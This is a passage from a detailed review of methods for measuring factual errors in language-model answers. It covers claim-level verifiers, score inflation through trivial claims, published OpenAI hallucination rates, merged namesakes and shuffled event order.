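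### Wikipedia first, then the web

FActScore has a different weakness, because it compares every claim in a biography with a single Wikipedia page. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because the fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. This is especially likely with relations, because they involve two entities and may be mentioned on only one entity's page. The loss of the government contract, for example, may appear on the Harwick Laboratory's page and not on Ortiz's. The verdict is correct by FActScore's definition, since the chosen source does not support the claim, but a reader would be wrong to take "not supported" to mean "false".

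Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to study how an answer's length affects its accuracy. A Llama model first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, GPT-4o-mini rewrites it to stand on its own, writes one Google query, and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results, with the "Missing" notes removed. A claim that neither stage supports counts as an error.

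To validate it, the researchers took 18 biographies written by three models, which yielded 786 claims. Three university students labeled every claim and could use the internet freely. The researchers used the majority label for each claim, and all three students agreed on 685.

| Evaluator | Agreement with the majority | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
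| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |

Part of FActScore's deficit comes from a difference in standards, because the students, unlike FActScore, could use the whole web. SAFE's time was measured without parallel processing. The test covered only 18 biographies, too few to justify reporting two decimal places.

Overall agreement does not show whether an evaluator tends to accept false claims or reject true ones. BAFE accepts a claim if either stage accepts it, so it is less likely than either stage alone to reject true claims but more likely to accept false ones. Suppose each stage wrongly rejects 20% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Then BAFE rejects only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of true claims, but it accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of false ones. If Llama is given a page that mentions Deng and Ortiz together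 and accepts "Deng taught Ortiz", no later step checks the claim.

### Open models and little-known entities

FActScore originally relied on OpenAI's commercial models, which are expensive to run on many texts. Lage and Ostermann tested whether models that anyone can download could replace them. Four such models checked the human-corrected claims from the FActScore study, and the table compares the resulting scores with those from human annotators. Each column covers one of the systems that wrote the biographies.

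| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Olmo accepted far too many claims. Qwen almost matched the annotators on InstructGPT's biographies, but its score for PerplexityAI was 19 points too low. A verifier can closely match the annotators in this table and still misjudge individual claims, because the false claims it accepts can cancel out the true claims it rejects.

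For the full evaluator, Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. This evaluator ranked ten models in the same order as the version of FActScore that uses ChatGPT as verifier, with a correlation above 0.99, but its scores were between 8 and 25 points lower. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%. The splitting as well as Gemma's verdicts may have lowered the scores. Open models can therefore be good enough to rank systems, but scores from different evaluators cannot be compared.

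The CREATE benchmark (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) asks models to link two entities through a chain of true triples, each stating a relation between two entities. The open model gpt-oss-120b judges whether each triple is true, apparently without looking anything up. One of the researchers checked 346 of the triples with web searches and found 274 true and 72 false. The judge rejected 94% of the false triples but also 23% of the true ones, or about 68 false triples and 63 true ones. It would therefore put the share of false triples at 38%, compared with 21% in the researcher's check.

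Many of the judge's mistakes involved little-known entities. It rejected a link between Rick McPhail and the German musician Thees Uhlmann on the grounds that no musician named Rick McPhail existed. It also rejected a doctoral student of the computer scientist Edmund Clarke for lack of any public record, and might reject Deng as a student of Ortiz for the same reason. The judge was also too strict when an entity was very general. For example, a strict judge could reject the true triple (Ortiz, founded, laboratory) because it does not specify which laboratory.

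### Current models as verifiers

More capable models catch more false claims, but they also reject true ones. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 5,020 sentences from long answers. With ten search snippets per sentence, GPT-4o-mini judged 79% of the sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. The paper's figures imply that about 81% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been slightly more accurate.

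With more evidence, the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini caught fell to 11% for twenty snippets and 9% for passages from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text interfered with its judgment. Another possible reason is that the right names are more likely to appear together in a larger amount of text. Wang and colleagues' method identifies pairs of entities that a sentence links, judges each link in the context of the whole sentence, and runs a new search for any link it can't settle. Adding these searches raised the share GPT-4o-mini caught to 52%. To reduce cost, the complete method checks structurally simple sentences as a whole. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80% of the unsupported sentences but accepted only 67% of the supported ones.

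SAFE did much worse in this test than in BAFE's validation. Its balanced accuracy on biographies was 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported sentences judged correctly and the share of unsupported sentences judged correctly, so the few false sentences count as much as the many true ones. Plain agreement mostly reflects the true ones. Wang and colleagues also used a different unit, the whole sentence, which they counted as unsupported if any claim in it failed.

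Better search would make automated fact-checking considerably more accurate. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of informal claims about climate, verdicts were worse with the retrieved evidence than with no evidence.

Supplying the right document does not solve the problem. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results on 29,320 LLM-AggreFact claims, each with its source document. As of November 2026, the best systems reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. One of them is the GauntletScore system, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells. It asks two fast commercial models about each claim, and consults a slower frontier model unless both find support with confidence. It accepts 82% of the supported claims and flags 77% of the unsupported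 ones. On their own, the two fast models accept 88–89% of the supported claims and flag about 66% of the unsupported ones.

The difference was largest for summaries of news articles, where one of the fast models caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries and GauntletScore caught 33. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer whom the article never names. AI agents sorted these errors and nobody checked the sorting, but the pattern fits the other evidence that a summary with the right names and one wrong relation can get past a strong verifier, even when the verifier is given the article.

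Verifiers make different mistakes, so the same text can get very different scores. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a small specialised verifier called *MiniCheck* found no support for 28.8% of 2,000 claims in AI-written answers on Reddit, while a general language model found none for 11.0%. Both verifiers rejected the same 8.7% of claims. With both verifiers, answers about finance had the most unsupported claims, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

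### Unsupported, contradicted and not checkable

A claim that fails verification may still be true. Evidence contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true. For example, the history contradicts "Deng taught Ortiz" because it calls Deng a former student of Ortiz. A claim is unsupported if the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts it. If the history mentions Marco's hiring and the lost contract but gives no date for either, then "Deng hired Marco before the laboratory lost the contract" is unsupported, even though it is false.

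Some claims cannot be checked because they express an opinion, such as "Deng was an inspiring director", or lack a necessary detail. Two annotators in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) agreed that "Exosomes can carry genetic material" was worth checking. They rejected a claim that a type of image model leads to "more accurate representations", presumably because it lacks a point of comparison. An evaluator such as VeriScore removes these claims before searching for evidence. If an evaluator keeps them, it will often count them as unsupported, which lowers the score.

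Models often confuse the verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 answered "not enough evidence" for 61 of 152 scientific claims that the evidence contradicted, and Mistral called 57 of the 152 supported. Qwen3 called only two of them supported, but it answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of 858 claims that the evidence supported.

Even an apparent contradiction may come from a search error. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) compared 76 model-generated facts with Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata seemed to contradict 26 of them, but in 24 cases the lookup had found the wrong entity. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film instead of the play, so the claim that Shakespeare wrote "Hamlet" failed the check. Wikidata confirmed none of the statements about who influenced whom, because its coverage of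 that relation is incomplete.

FActScore, SAFE and BAFE all merge "contradicted" with "unsupported". *CoVer* goes further and returns "refuted" whenever the evidence for a claim fails its second check, even if nothing contradicts the claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, kept the verdicts apart, and their results show how much depends on this choice. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and drew a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the subjects. On average, those pages supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Three error rates follow from the same verdicts:

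- Contradicted claims as a share of all claims: 1.2%
- Contradicted claims as a share of those the page settles, averaged over articles: 2.9%
- Contradicted and unsupported claims as a share of all claims: about 32%

Saeed and Razniewski attribute most of the unsupported claims to gaps in Wikipedia. As the articles moved from well-known to obscure subjects, the unsupported share rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less. But encyclopedias rarely include statements that an event didn't happen. If GPT-5 mini credited Ortiz with an invented prize, no page would contradict it, so the unsupported claims can include inventions as well as obscure truths. They can also include well-documented relations, because the researchers compared each claim only with the page about the article's subject, and the relation may be on the other entity's page.

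The 1.2% is uncertain too. A person reviewed 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found that only 24 of the claims were contradicted, so at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

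## Turning verdicts into a hallucination rate

Even if every verdict is correct, the same verdicts can give very different error rates. Suppose someone asks a model how Lena Ortiz and Paul Deng knew each other, and a decomposer splits the answer into ten claims:

1. Paul Deng taught Lena Ortiz.
2. Lena Ortiz founded the Harwick Laboratory.
3. Lena Ortiz founded a laboratory.
4. The Harwick Laboratory is a laboratory.
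5. Paul Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory in 2003.
6. Paul Deng was a director.
7. Marco is Lena Ortiz's brother.
8. Lena Ortiz has a brother.
9. Paul Deng hired Marco.
10. The Harwick Laboratory lost a government contract.

Only the first of the ten claims is false, so the claim-level rate is 10%. Claims 3, 4, 6 and 8 are trivial or repeat part of another claim. Without them, one of six claims is false, and the rate is 17%. If the evaluator counts only claims that answer the question, the rate is 100%, because the first claim is the only one that does. An evaluator that counts answers containing any error would also mark this answer as wrong.

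### Precision and the target K

A model can get a high FActScore by saying little. An answer that consists of "Lena Ortiz founded the Harwick Laboratory" scores 100%. For SAFE, Wei and colleagues therefore added a target number of true claims, K, and Song and colleagues adopted the same score for VeriScore. For an answer with C claims, S of them supported,

P = S/C
R = min(S/K, 1)
F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

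P is precision, and R is a stand-in for factual recall. A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over all prompts. Substituting P and R gives a shorter form:

F1@K = 2S / (C + max(S, K))

A short answer with 10 claims, all true, has a precision of 100%, while a long one with 40 claims, 32 of them true, has a precision of 80%.

| K | Short answer, F1@K | Long answer, F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
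| 12 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The ranking changes between K = 12 and K = 13. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given kind of prompt. Adding a wordy model to the comparison can therefore raise K and reverse the order of two other models whose answers have not changed. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that models' behaviour cannot show how many facts a good answer needs, because that depends on the question and the level of detail it asks for.

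F1@K also rewards guessing when an answer has fewer than K true claims. Each added claim raises C by 1, and a true one also raises S by 1. By the shorter formula, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. At a score of 0.6, a model gains on average from adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of being true, even if the claim is probably false. Once an answer has K true claims, another claim raises the expected score only if it is at least about as likely to be true as the answer's other claims.

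### Repeated and trivial claims

F1@K counts any true claim toward its target, so "Lena Ortiz has a brother" improves both precision and the recall term. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such claims can also raise a FActScore. When asked for obvious facts about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words, a model scored 100%, compared with 81.5% when asked for an ordinary biography of him.

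They then trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of trivial or repeated statements, even in response to ordinary prompts. The table shows the scores for 112 people, with and without the Core filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
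| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% on FActScore after learning to write trivial biographies. With Core it scored 0.7%.

Before verification, Core chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if not
subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse

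A further condition requires a set share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from. The weight measures how much a claim says beyond what is true of almost any subject of the same kind:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

For biographies, H contains statements such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A classifier estimates how probable a claim is given each statement, and Core uses the highest estimate. A claim that follows from H gets a weight of about zero, and Core can remove it by subtracting a small constant from every weight. In the Harwick answer, "Paul Deng was a director" follows from the claim that he became director of the laboratory in 2003. Core can keep only one of these two claims and would keep the longer one because it is less predictable.

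This preference can help expose false relations. If a decomposer produces "Paul Deng taught Lena Ortiz", "Paul Deng was a teacher" and "Lena Ortiz was a student", Core keeps the first claim if it is less probable than the other two combined, so the true fragments do not lower the hallucination rate. But Core only selects from the claims it receives, so it cannot recover the relation if the decomposer produced only the fragments.

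Jiang and colleagues also made some true claims in ordinary biographies false, which lowered the average FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding ten trivial sentences to each biography then raised it to 57.0%, above the original score. With Core, the score fell from 49.6% to 41.0% and rose only to 42.2% after padding. These tests show that Core is harder to inflate with padding, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare its scores with human judgments. Core also favors surprising claims, which are not always important. A birthday, for example, is hard to predict but may be of little interest to the person asking.

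### Weighting claims by importance

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) weights claims by how much they matter to the question. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether it is true. The paper's VITAL measures include the share of vital claims that the evidence supports and the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim.

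To test them, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, some with a single answer and others open-ended, such as a request for a biography. GPT-4o then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one that falsified the most important piece of information and one that removed it. In the false version of an answer about Geronimo's tribe, "Apache" became "Sioux" in the first sentence.

| Question type and version | FActScore | Vital claims supported | Answers with an unsupported vital claim |
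|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 45.0% |
| Single answer, falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| Single answer, removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Open-ended, original | 83.6% | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| Open-ended, falsified | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Open-ended, removed | 83.6% | 82.9% | 45.5% |

For single-answer questions, a false key claim lowered the FActScore by 6 points and the share of supported vital claims by 24. For open-ended questions, the drops were 5 and 7 points. GPT-4o labeled 11 of the 29 claims in an average open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 in a single-answer one, so each vital claim counted for less in the open-ended answers. Wanner and colleagues point out that it is unclear which facts matter most in a biography, so weighting helps least with the kind of text FActScore was designed for.

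None of these measures penalised removing the key fact, since they cover only what an answer contains. The share of answers with an unsupported vital claim fell, because the shortened answers had fewer claims that could be unsupported. That share was high before any editing. It includes GPT-4o's own mistakes and true claims that the supplied sources did not cover, so a flag on a single answer is weak evidence of a serious error.

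When every claim has equal weight, precision increasingly understates the effect of swapping two people's roles as the text gets longer. If "Paul Deng taught Lena Ortiz" is the only error among n claims, it lowers precision by 1/n, which is 10 percentage points in a ten-claim answer but only half a point in a laboratory history with 200 claims. The reader of the history is just as mistaken about who taught whom. The error may also change how the reader understands true claims. If the history correctly says that Deng took over the laboratory from Ortiz in 2003, the reader will think a teacher succeeded his student, but the claim still counts as fully correct.

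Weighting claims by importance can reduce this problem. If the exchanged role has a weight of 10 and each of 99 true claims has a weight of 1, the weighted precision is 99/109, or 91%, instead of 99%. But the 10 is arbitrary, and Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights. They expect the right weights to depend on the question. For example, who taught whom is vital in an answer about how Ortiz and Deng knew each other, but it is only background in an answer about Marco.

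### Recall against a list of facts

Jafari and colleagues measure recall by comparing the answer with a list of facts that it should contain. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, merge duplicates and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they compute

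importance = α · relevance + β · salience
weighted recall = (total importance of the facts covered) / (total importance of all the facts)

The numbers α and β set the balance between the relevance and salience ratings. Suppose the list for Ortiz has ten facts, one of which is that she taught Deng, and a biography of 100 claims says that Deng taught her but is otherwise correct and complete. The error lowers precision by 1 point and unweighted recall by 10, because the true relation is missing and the list has ten facts however long the answer is. If the relation has the top rating for both relevance and salience, the other nine facts have middling ratings, and α = β = 1, weighted recall falls by 2/11, or 18 points. Weighted recall therefore measures the damage better, provided that the list includes the relation and the judge notices the reversal.

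All six models tested, which were fairly small or old, had lower recall than precision on biographies and on LongForm, a set of varied writing tasks. On LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on many topics, three of the six had higher recall than precision. The models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the whole list. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the highest recall on LongFact, 44.4%, by making about eight claims for every fact on the list, and had the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact and reached 42.6% recall with 38.6% precision.

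The absolute figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's biographies had a precision of 13.3% and a recall of 9.1%, while ChatGPT had a precision of 58% in the FActScore study. In the tests by Jafari and colleagues, most failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the low precision probably reflects how little evidence the system retrieved. The lists were also short, averaging 11.4 facts per biography, and a different search could have produced a different list.

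### From claims to answers

Someone who relies on a whole answer may care less about the share of wrong claims than about whether the answer contains any error. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, a claim is right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Claim-level rate | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
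|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A model that gets 98% of its claims right would thus write a 100-claim report without a mistake only about one time in eight. For nine in ten such reports to be free of errors, the model would have to get only about 0.1% of its claims wrong.

Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses the two Paul Dengs may get the director's degree, birthplace and publications wrong in the same answer. Clustering lowers the answer-level rate, because the same number of errors affects fewer answers. The claim-level rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many answers contain a mistake. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer has 100 claims, the answer-level rate could be as low as 2%, if the errors fill whole answers, or as high as 100%, if each answer contains two errors.

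### GPT-5's published rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports claim-level and answer-level rates for the same answers. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the claims and looked for errors. The claim-level rate counts minor and major errors, but the answer-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. The table compares OpenAI's figures with the formula's prediction for answers with any error.

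| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, predicted | Answers with a major error, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response at 95.5% accuracy means about 7.5 claims in total (7.2/0.955). If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5). The reported figure is only a sixth of that.

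Much of the difference must arise because the rate for whole answers counts only "major" errors. One hundred answers from gpt-5-thinking would contain about 34 wrong claims. If all of these were major, they would have to fall in about five answers, with about seven in each, which is nearly every claim in an answer of average length. Most of the errors were probably minor. If major errors were independent and 4.8% of answers contained at least one, about one wrong claim in seven would be major. For the other three models, the share would be about one in five. These shares would be somewhat higher if major errors clustered, because some answers would then contain several.

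Clustering probably also lowers the share of answers with any error, perhaps by a lot. If all of gpt-5-thinking's errors fell in a tenth of its answers, with 45% of the claims wrong in each, about 10% of answers would contain an error, not 29%. Variation in length also lowers the share, but by less. The system card does not report the share of answers with any error, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how strong the clustering was. It also does not define "major" where it reports these rates, so a swapped role such as "Deng taught Ortiz" could count as major or not.

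The rates are uncertain because people agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify errors that people had missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is probably more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on all of them.

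The choice of measure affects both gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate and its advantage over o3. On the ChatGPT prompts, its share of wrong claims (4.5%) was 2.8 times lower than o3's, and its share of answers with a major error (4.8%) was 4.6 times lower. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI counted only claims and found that gpt-5-thinking made more than five times fewer errors than o3, both with and without browsing. On SimpleQA, where each answer is essentially a single claim and the models had no web access, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of the questions and o3 on 46%.

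### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's later announcements mostly describe changes from one model to the next. In March 2026, *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The formula predicts a gap like this when answers are long. With 25 independent claims per answer, cutting the claim-level rate from 6% to 4% would lower the answer-level rate from 79% to 64%, a relative drop of 19%. For very short answers, the two rates would fall by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.4 may also have written longer answers, which would have widened the gap.

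Counting only major errors can make progress look different. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, on ChatGPT queries with search turned on and reasoning effort at its maximum. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which counted wrong claims and answers with a major error, found the model on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The prompts and settings may also have differed, so the definition of an error may not explain the whole difference.

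The reported improvement also depends on the model chosen for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, counted answers with any error and found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document about ChatGPT updates, reported error rates roughly 60% lower for an updated Sol than for the faster GPT-5.5 Instant. That evaluation counted both wrong claims and answers with any error, on three sets of difficult prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by more than 60% on medical, legal and financial prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

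OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again counted answers that contained any error and reported substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. The test used conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's error, and OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use. This selection can also exaggerate improvement if some of the flagged answers came from the older model in the comparison, because the test then includes questions that model is already known to have got wrong.

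The Astra card and the two GPT-5.6 documents do not specify whether the models could search the web during these hallucination tests. Their results are therefore hard to compare with GPT-5's 4.5%, which OpenAI measured with browsing enabled. None of the published rates separates false relations from wrong names, wrong dates or invented details, so a lower rate does not show that a model mixes up entities' roles less often.

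## When true claims add up to a false account

The error rates in the last section all came from judging each claim separately. A text gets a perfect score if every claim in it is true, even if the claims together mislead the reader. "Deng hired Ortiz's brother Marco. The laboratory lost a government contract" would score 100%, although it suggests that the hiring led to the loss, which actually happened first.

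Scoring a text claim by claim depends on three premises:

1. The text conveys nothing beyond its claims.
2. An evaluator can judge each claim without the others.
3. The share of supported claims measures the accuracy of the whole text.

The first two amount to an independence assumption, under which a text is true if each of its claims is true by itself. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that language models easily produce false texts made up of true claims.

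### Testing the premises

The first premise fails when the arrangement of sentences carries information. Linguists use the word implicature for something a reader infers that no sentence states, such as the link between Marco's hiring and the lost contract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim into atoms will preserve its truth. A split that preserves truth may still lose an implicature.

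In principle, the premise still holds if the list of claims is complete. If the decomposer had also written "Deng hired Marco before the laboratory lost the contract", a verifier could have rejected that claim. But twenty events form 190 pairs. If the text presents the events as one sequence, 19 comparisons between neighbouring events are enough to confirm the order, but a cause can link any two events. If the decomposer listed every possible link, the score would include many statements that the text never suggested, so it has to judge which links a reader would infer.

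The second premise fails when the truth of a claim depends on the sentences around it. "Paul Deng has a doctorate in chemistry" is true of the chemist but false of the laboratory director with the same name. Decontextualisation is meant to settle which man the claim concerns, but in Gunjal and Durrett's tests it reduced such confusion without eliminating it. Wang and colleagues judge each link between two entities within its full sentence. This preserves any negation, quantity or name of the person who made an allegation, but the detail that distinguishes the two Dengs may be in another paragraph.

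Besides unequal importance, which the weighted scores try to correct, omission is a problem for the third premise. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines which facts from a news article remain after several language models discuss it. A model then compared the remaining facts with the full list and judged whether they would seriously mislead a reader. Losing a caveat, a condition or a piece of counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading, even when there were many of them. Factual precision would stay at 100%, because each remaining fact is still true. Factual recall would fall, but by no more than for any other missing fact of the same weight.

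### Merged identities

Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model described them as a single man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the model's paragraph, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

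The AmbigBio dataset was built to test how often this happens, using 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 people or other entities share each name. For each name, a search step retrieved the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, often from the pages of several namesakes. The model then had to write a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

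Their corrected score, D-FActScore, adds two steps to FActScore. First, it groups the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual. Then it links each group to the one person in the source who fits it best, and checks the group's claims against information about that person only:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a]

The inner sum runs over the claims *a* in group *i*, Cᵢ is the part of the source about the person linked to that group, and |A| is the number of claims in the whole text. Suppose a biography of Paul Deng contains eight true claims about the director and two about the chemist, but reads as if they were one man. FActScore would be 100%. D-FActScore would link all ten claims to the director, reject the two about the chemist, and give 80%. If the biography clearly described two men, the claims would form two groups and both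 scores would be 100%.

Three human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think the text described, and how many people it actually drew information about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
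| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies almost always read as the life of one person but drew on 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT's responses usually indicated that several people shared the name. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on the corrected metric, D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which keeps each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but separated the namesakes better.

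The automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 groups the claims and ChatGPT verifies them, ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did. Its scores for single biographies had a correlation of 0.75 with theirs, but they were too high. It gave Llama 86.4%, about 9 points below the automatic FActScore, which is only about half the gap of more than 16 points that the annotators found.

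Putting examples with ambiguous names in the prompt to prevent the mistake did not consistently raise the scores. Using a larger model made little difference either. On all 500 names, the automatic score was 86.0% for the Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 86.4% for the one with 70 billion. The results show that claim-by-claim scoring can miss the error, but they don't measure how often current models make it, because all the models tested are now old.

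D-FActScore also needs a source that distinguishes people with the same name. Wikipedia does this with a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which profiles, publication lists and news stories belong to the same Paul Deng, and a mistake there would reproduce the error that the score should detect.

### Events in the wrong order

A text can also describe the right people but misrepresent what led to what. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) illustrate this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy.

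They built a benchmark of such texts, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount, which they measured as

shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n−1)/2)

Here n is the number of events, and an inversion is a pair of events in the wrong order. The denominator is the number of pairs, so the degree is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. The Harwick account has four events (the founding, Deng's appointment, the lost contract and Marco's hiring), which make six pairs. Swapping the last two events creates one inversion, so the degree is 1/6, or about 0.17.

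Each summary yielded four false versions. The easiest to detect had a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, close to a full reversal, and the hardest ("extreme") had a degree of 0.05 to 0.15. GPT-4o-mini wrote each version one event at a time because it often departed from the shuffled order when given the whole list. Evaluators then scored correct and false versions against the source texts, which averaged about 4,200 words. The table gives the AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

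| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore could not tell the correct and false versions apart at any level, even when nearly the whole story ran backwards. This follows from its design, since both versions contain the same events. The same model did better when it read the whole text, so splitting the text had removed information the model could use. But its performance was still two thirds of the way from perfect to chance, which is too poor to trust any single verdict.

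One objection to the benchmark is that a text can describe events out of order and still be correct, as in "The laboratory lost a contract in 2005. Ortiz had founded it in 1994." To guard against this, Zheng and colleagues told the model at each step of generating a false text that the new event happened after everything already in the text, so the result should present the events as a sequence. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, then checked 200 false texts. They judged that at least 96% at each level differed in meaning from the correct version, and that at least 98% left the events intact.

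The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every correct and false text in another narrative style, such as flashback, while preserving its meaning. Paraphrases of correct stories still counted as correct. The evaluators gave originals and paraphrases similar scores, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that a change of narrative style does not mislead the evaluators. This is weak evidence of understanding, because an evaluator that ignores order would also score both versions alike. The instructions and the human check answer the objection better. Some uncertainty remains at the extreme level, where the few exchanged events may belong to separate subplots, so that the new order hardly changes the story.

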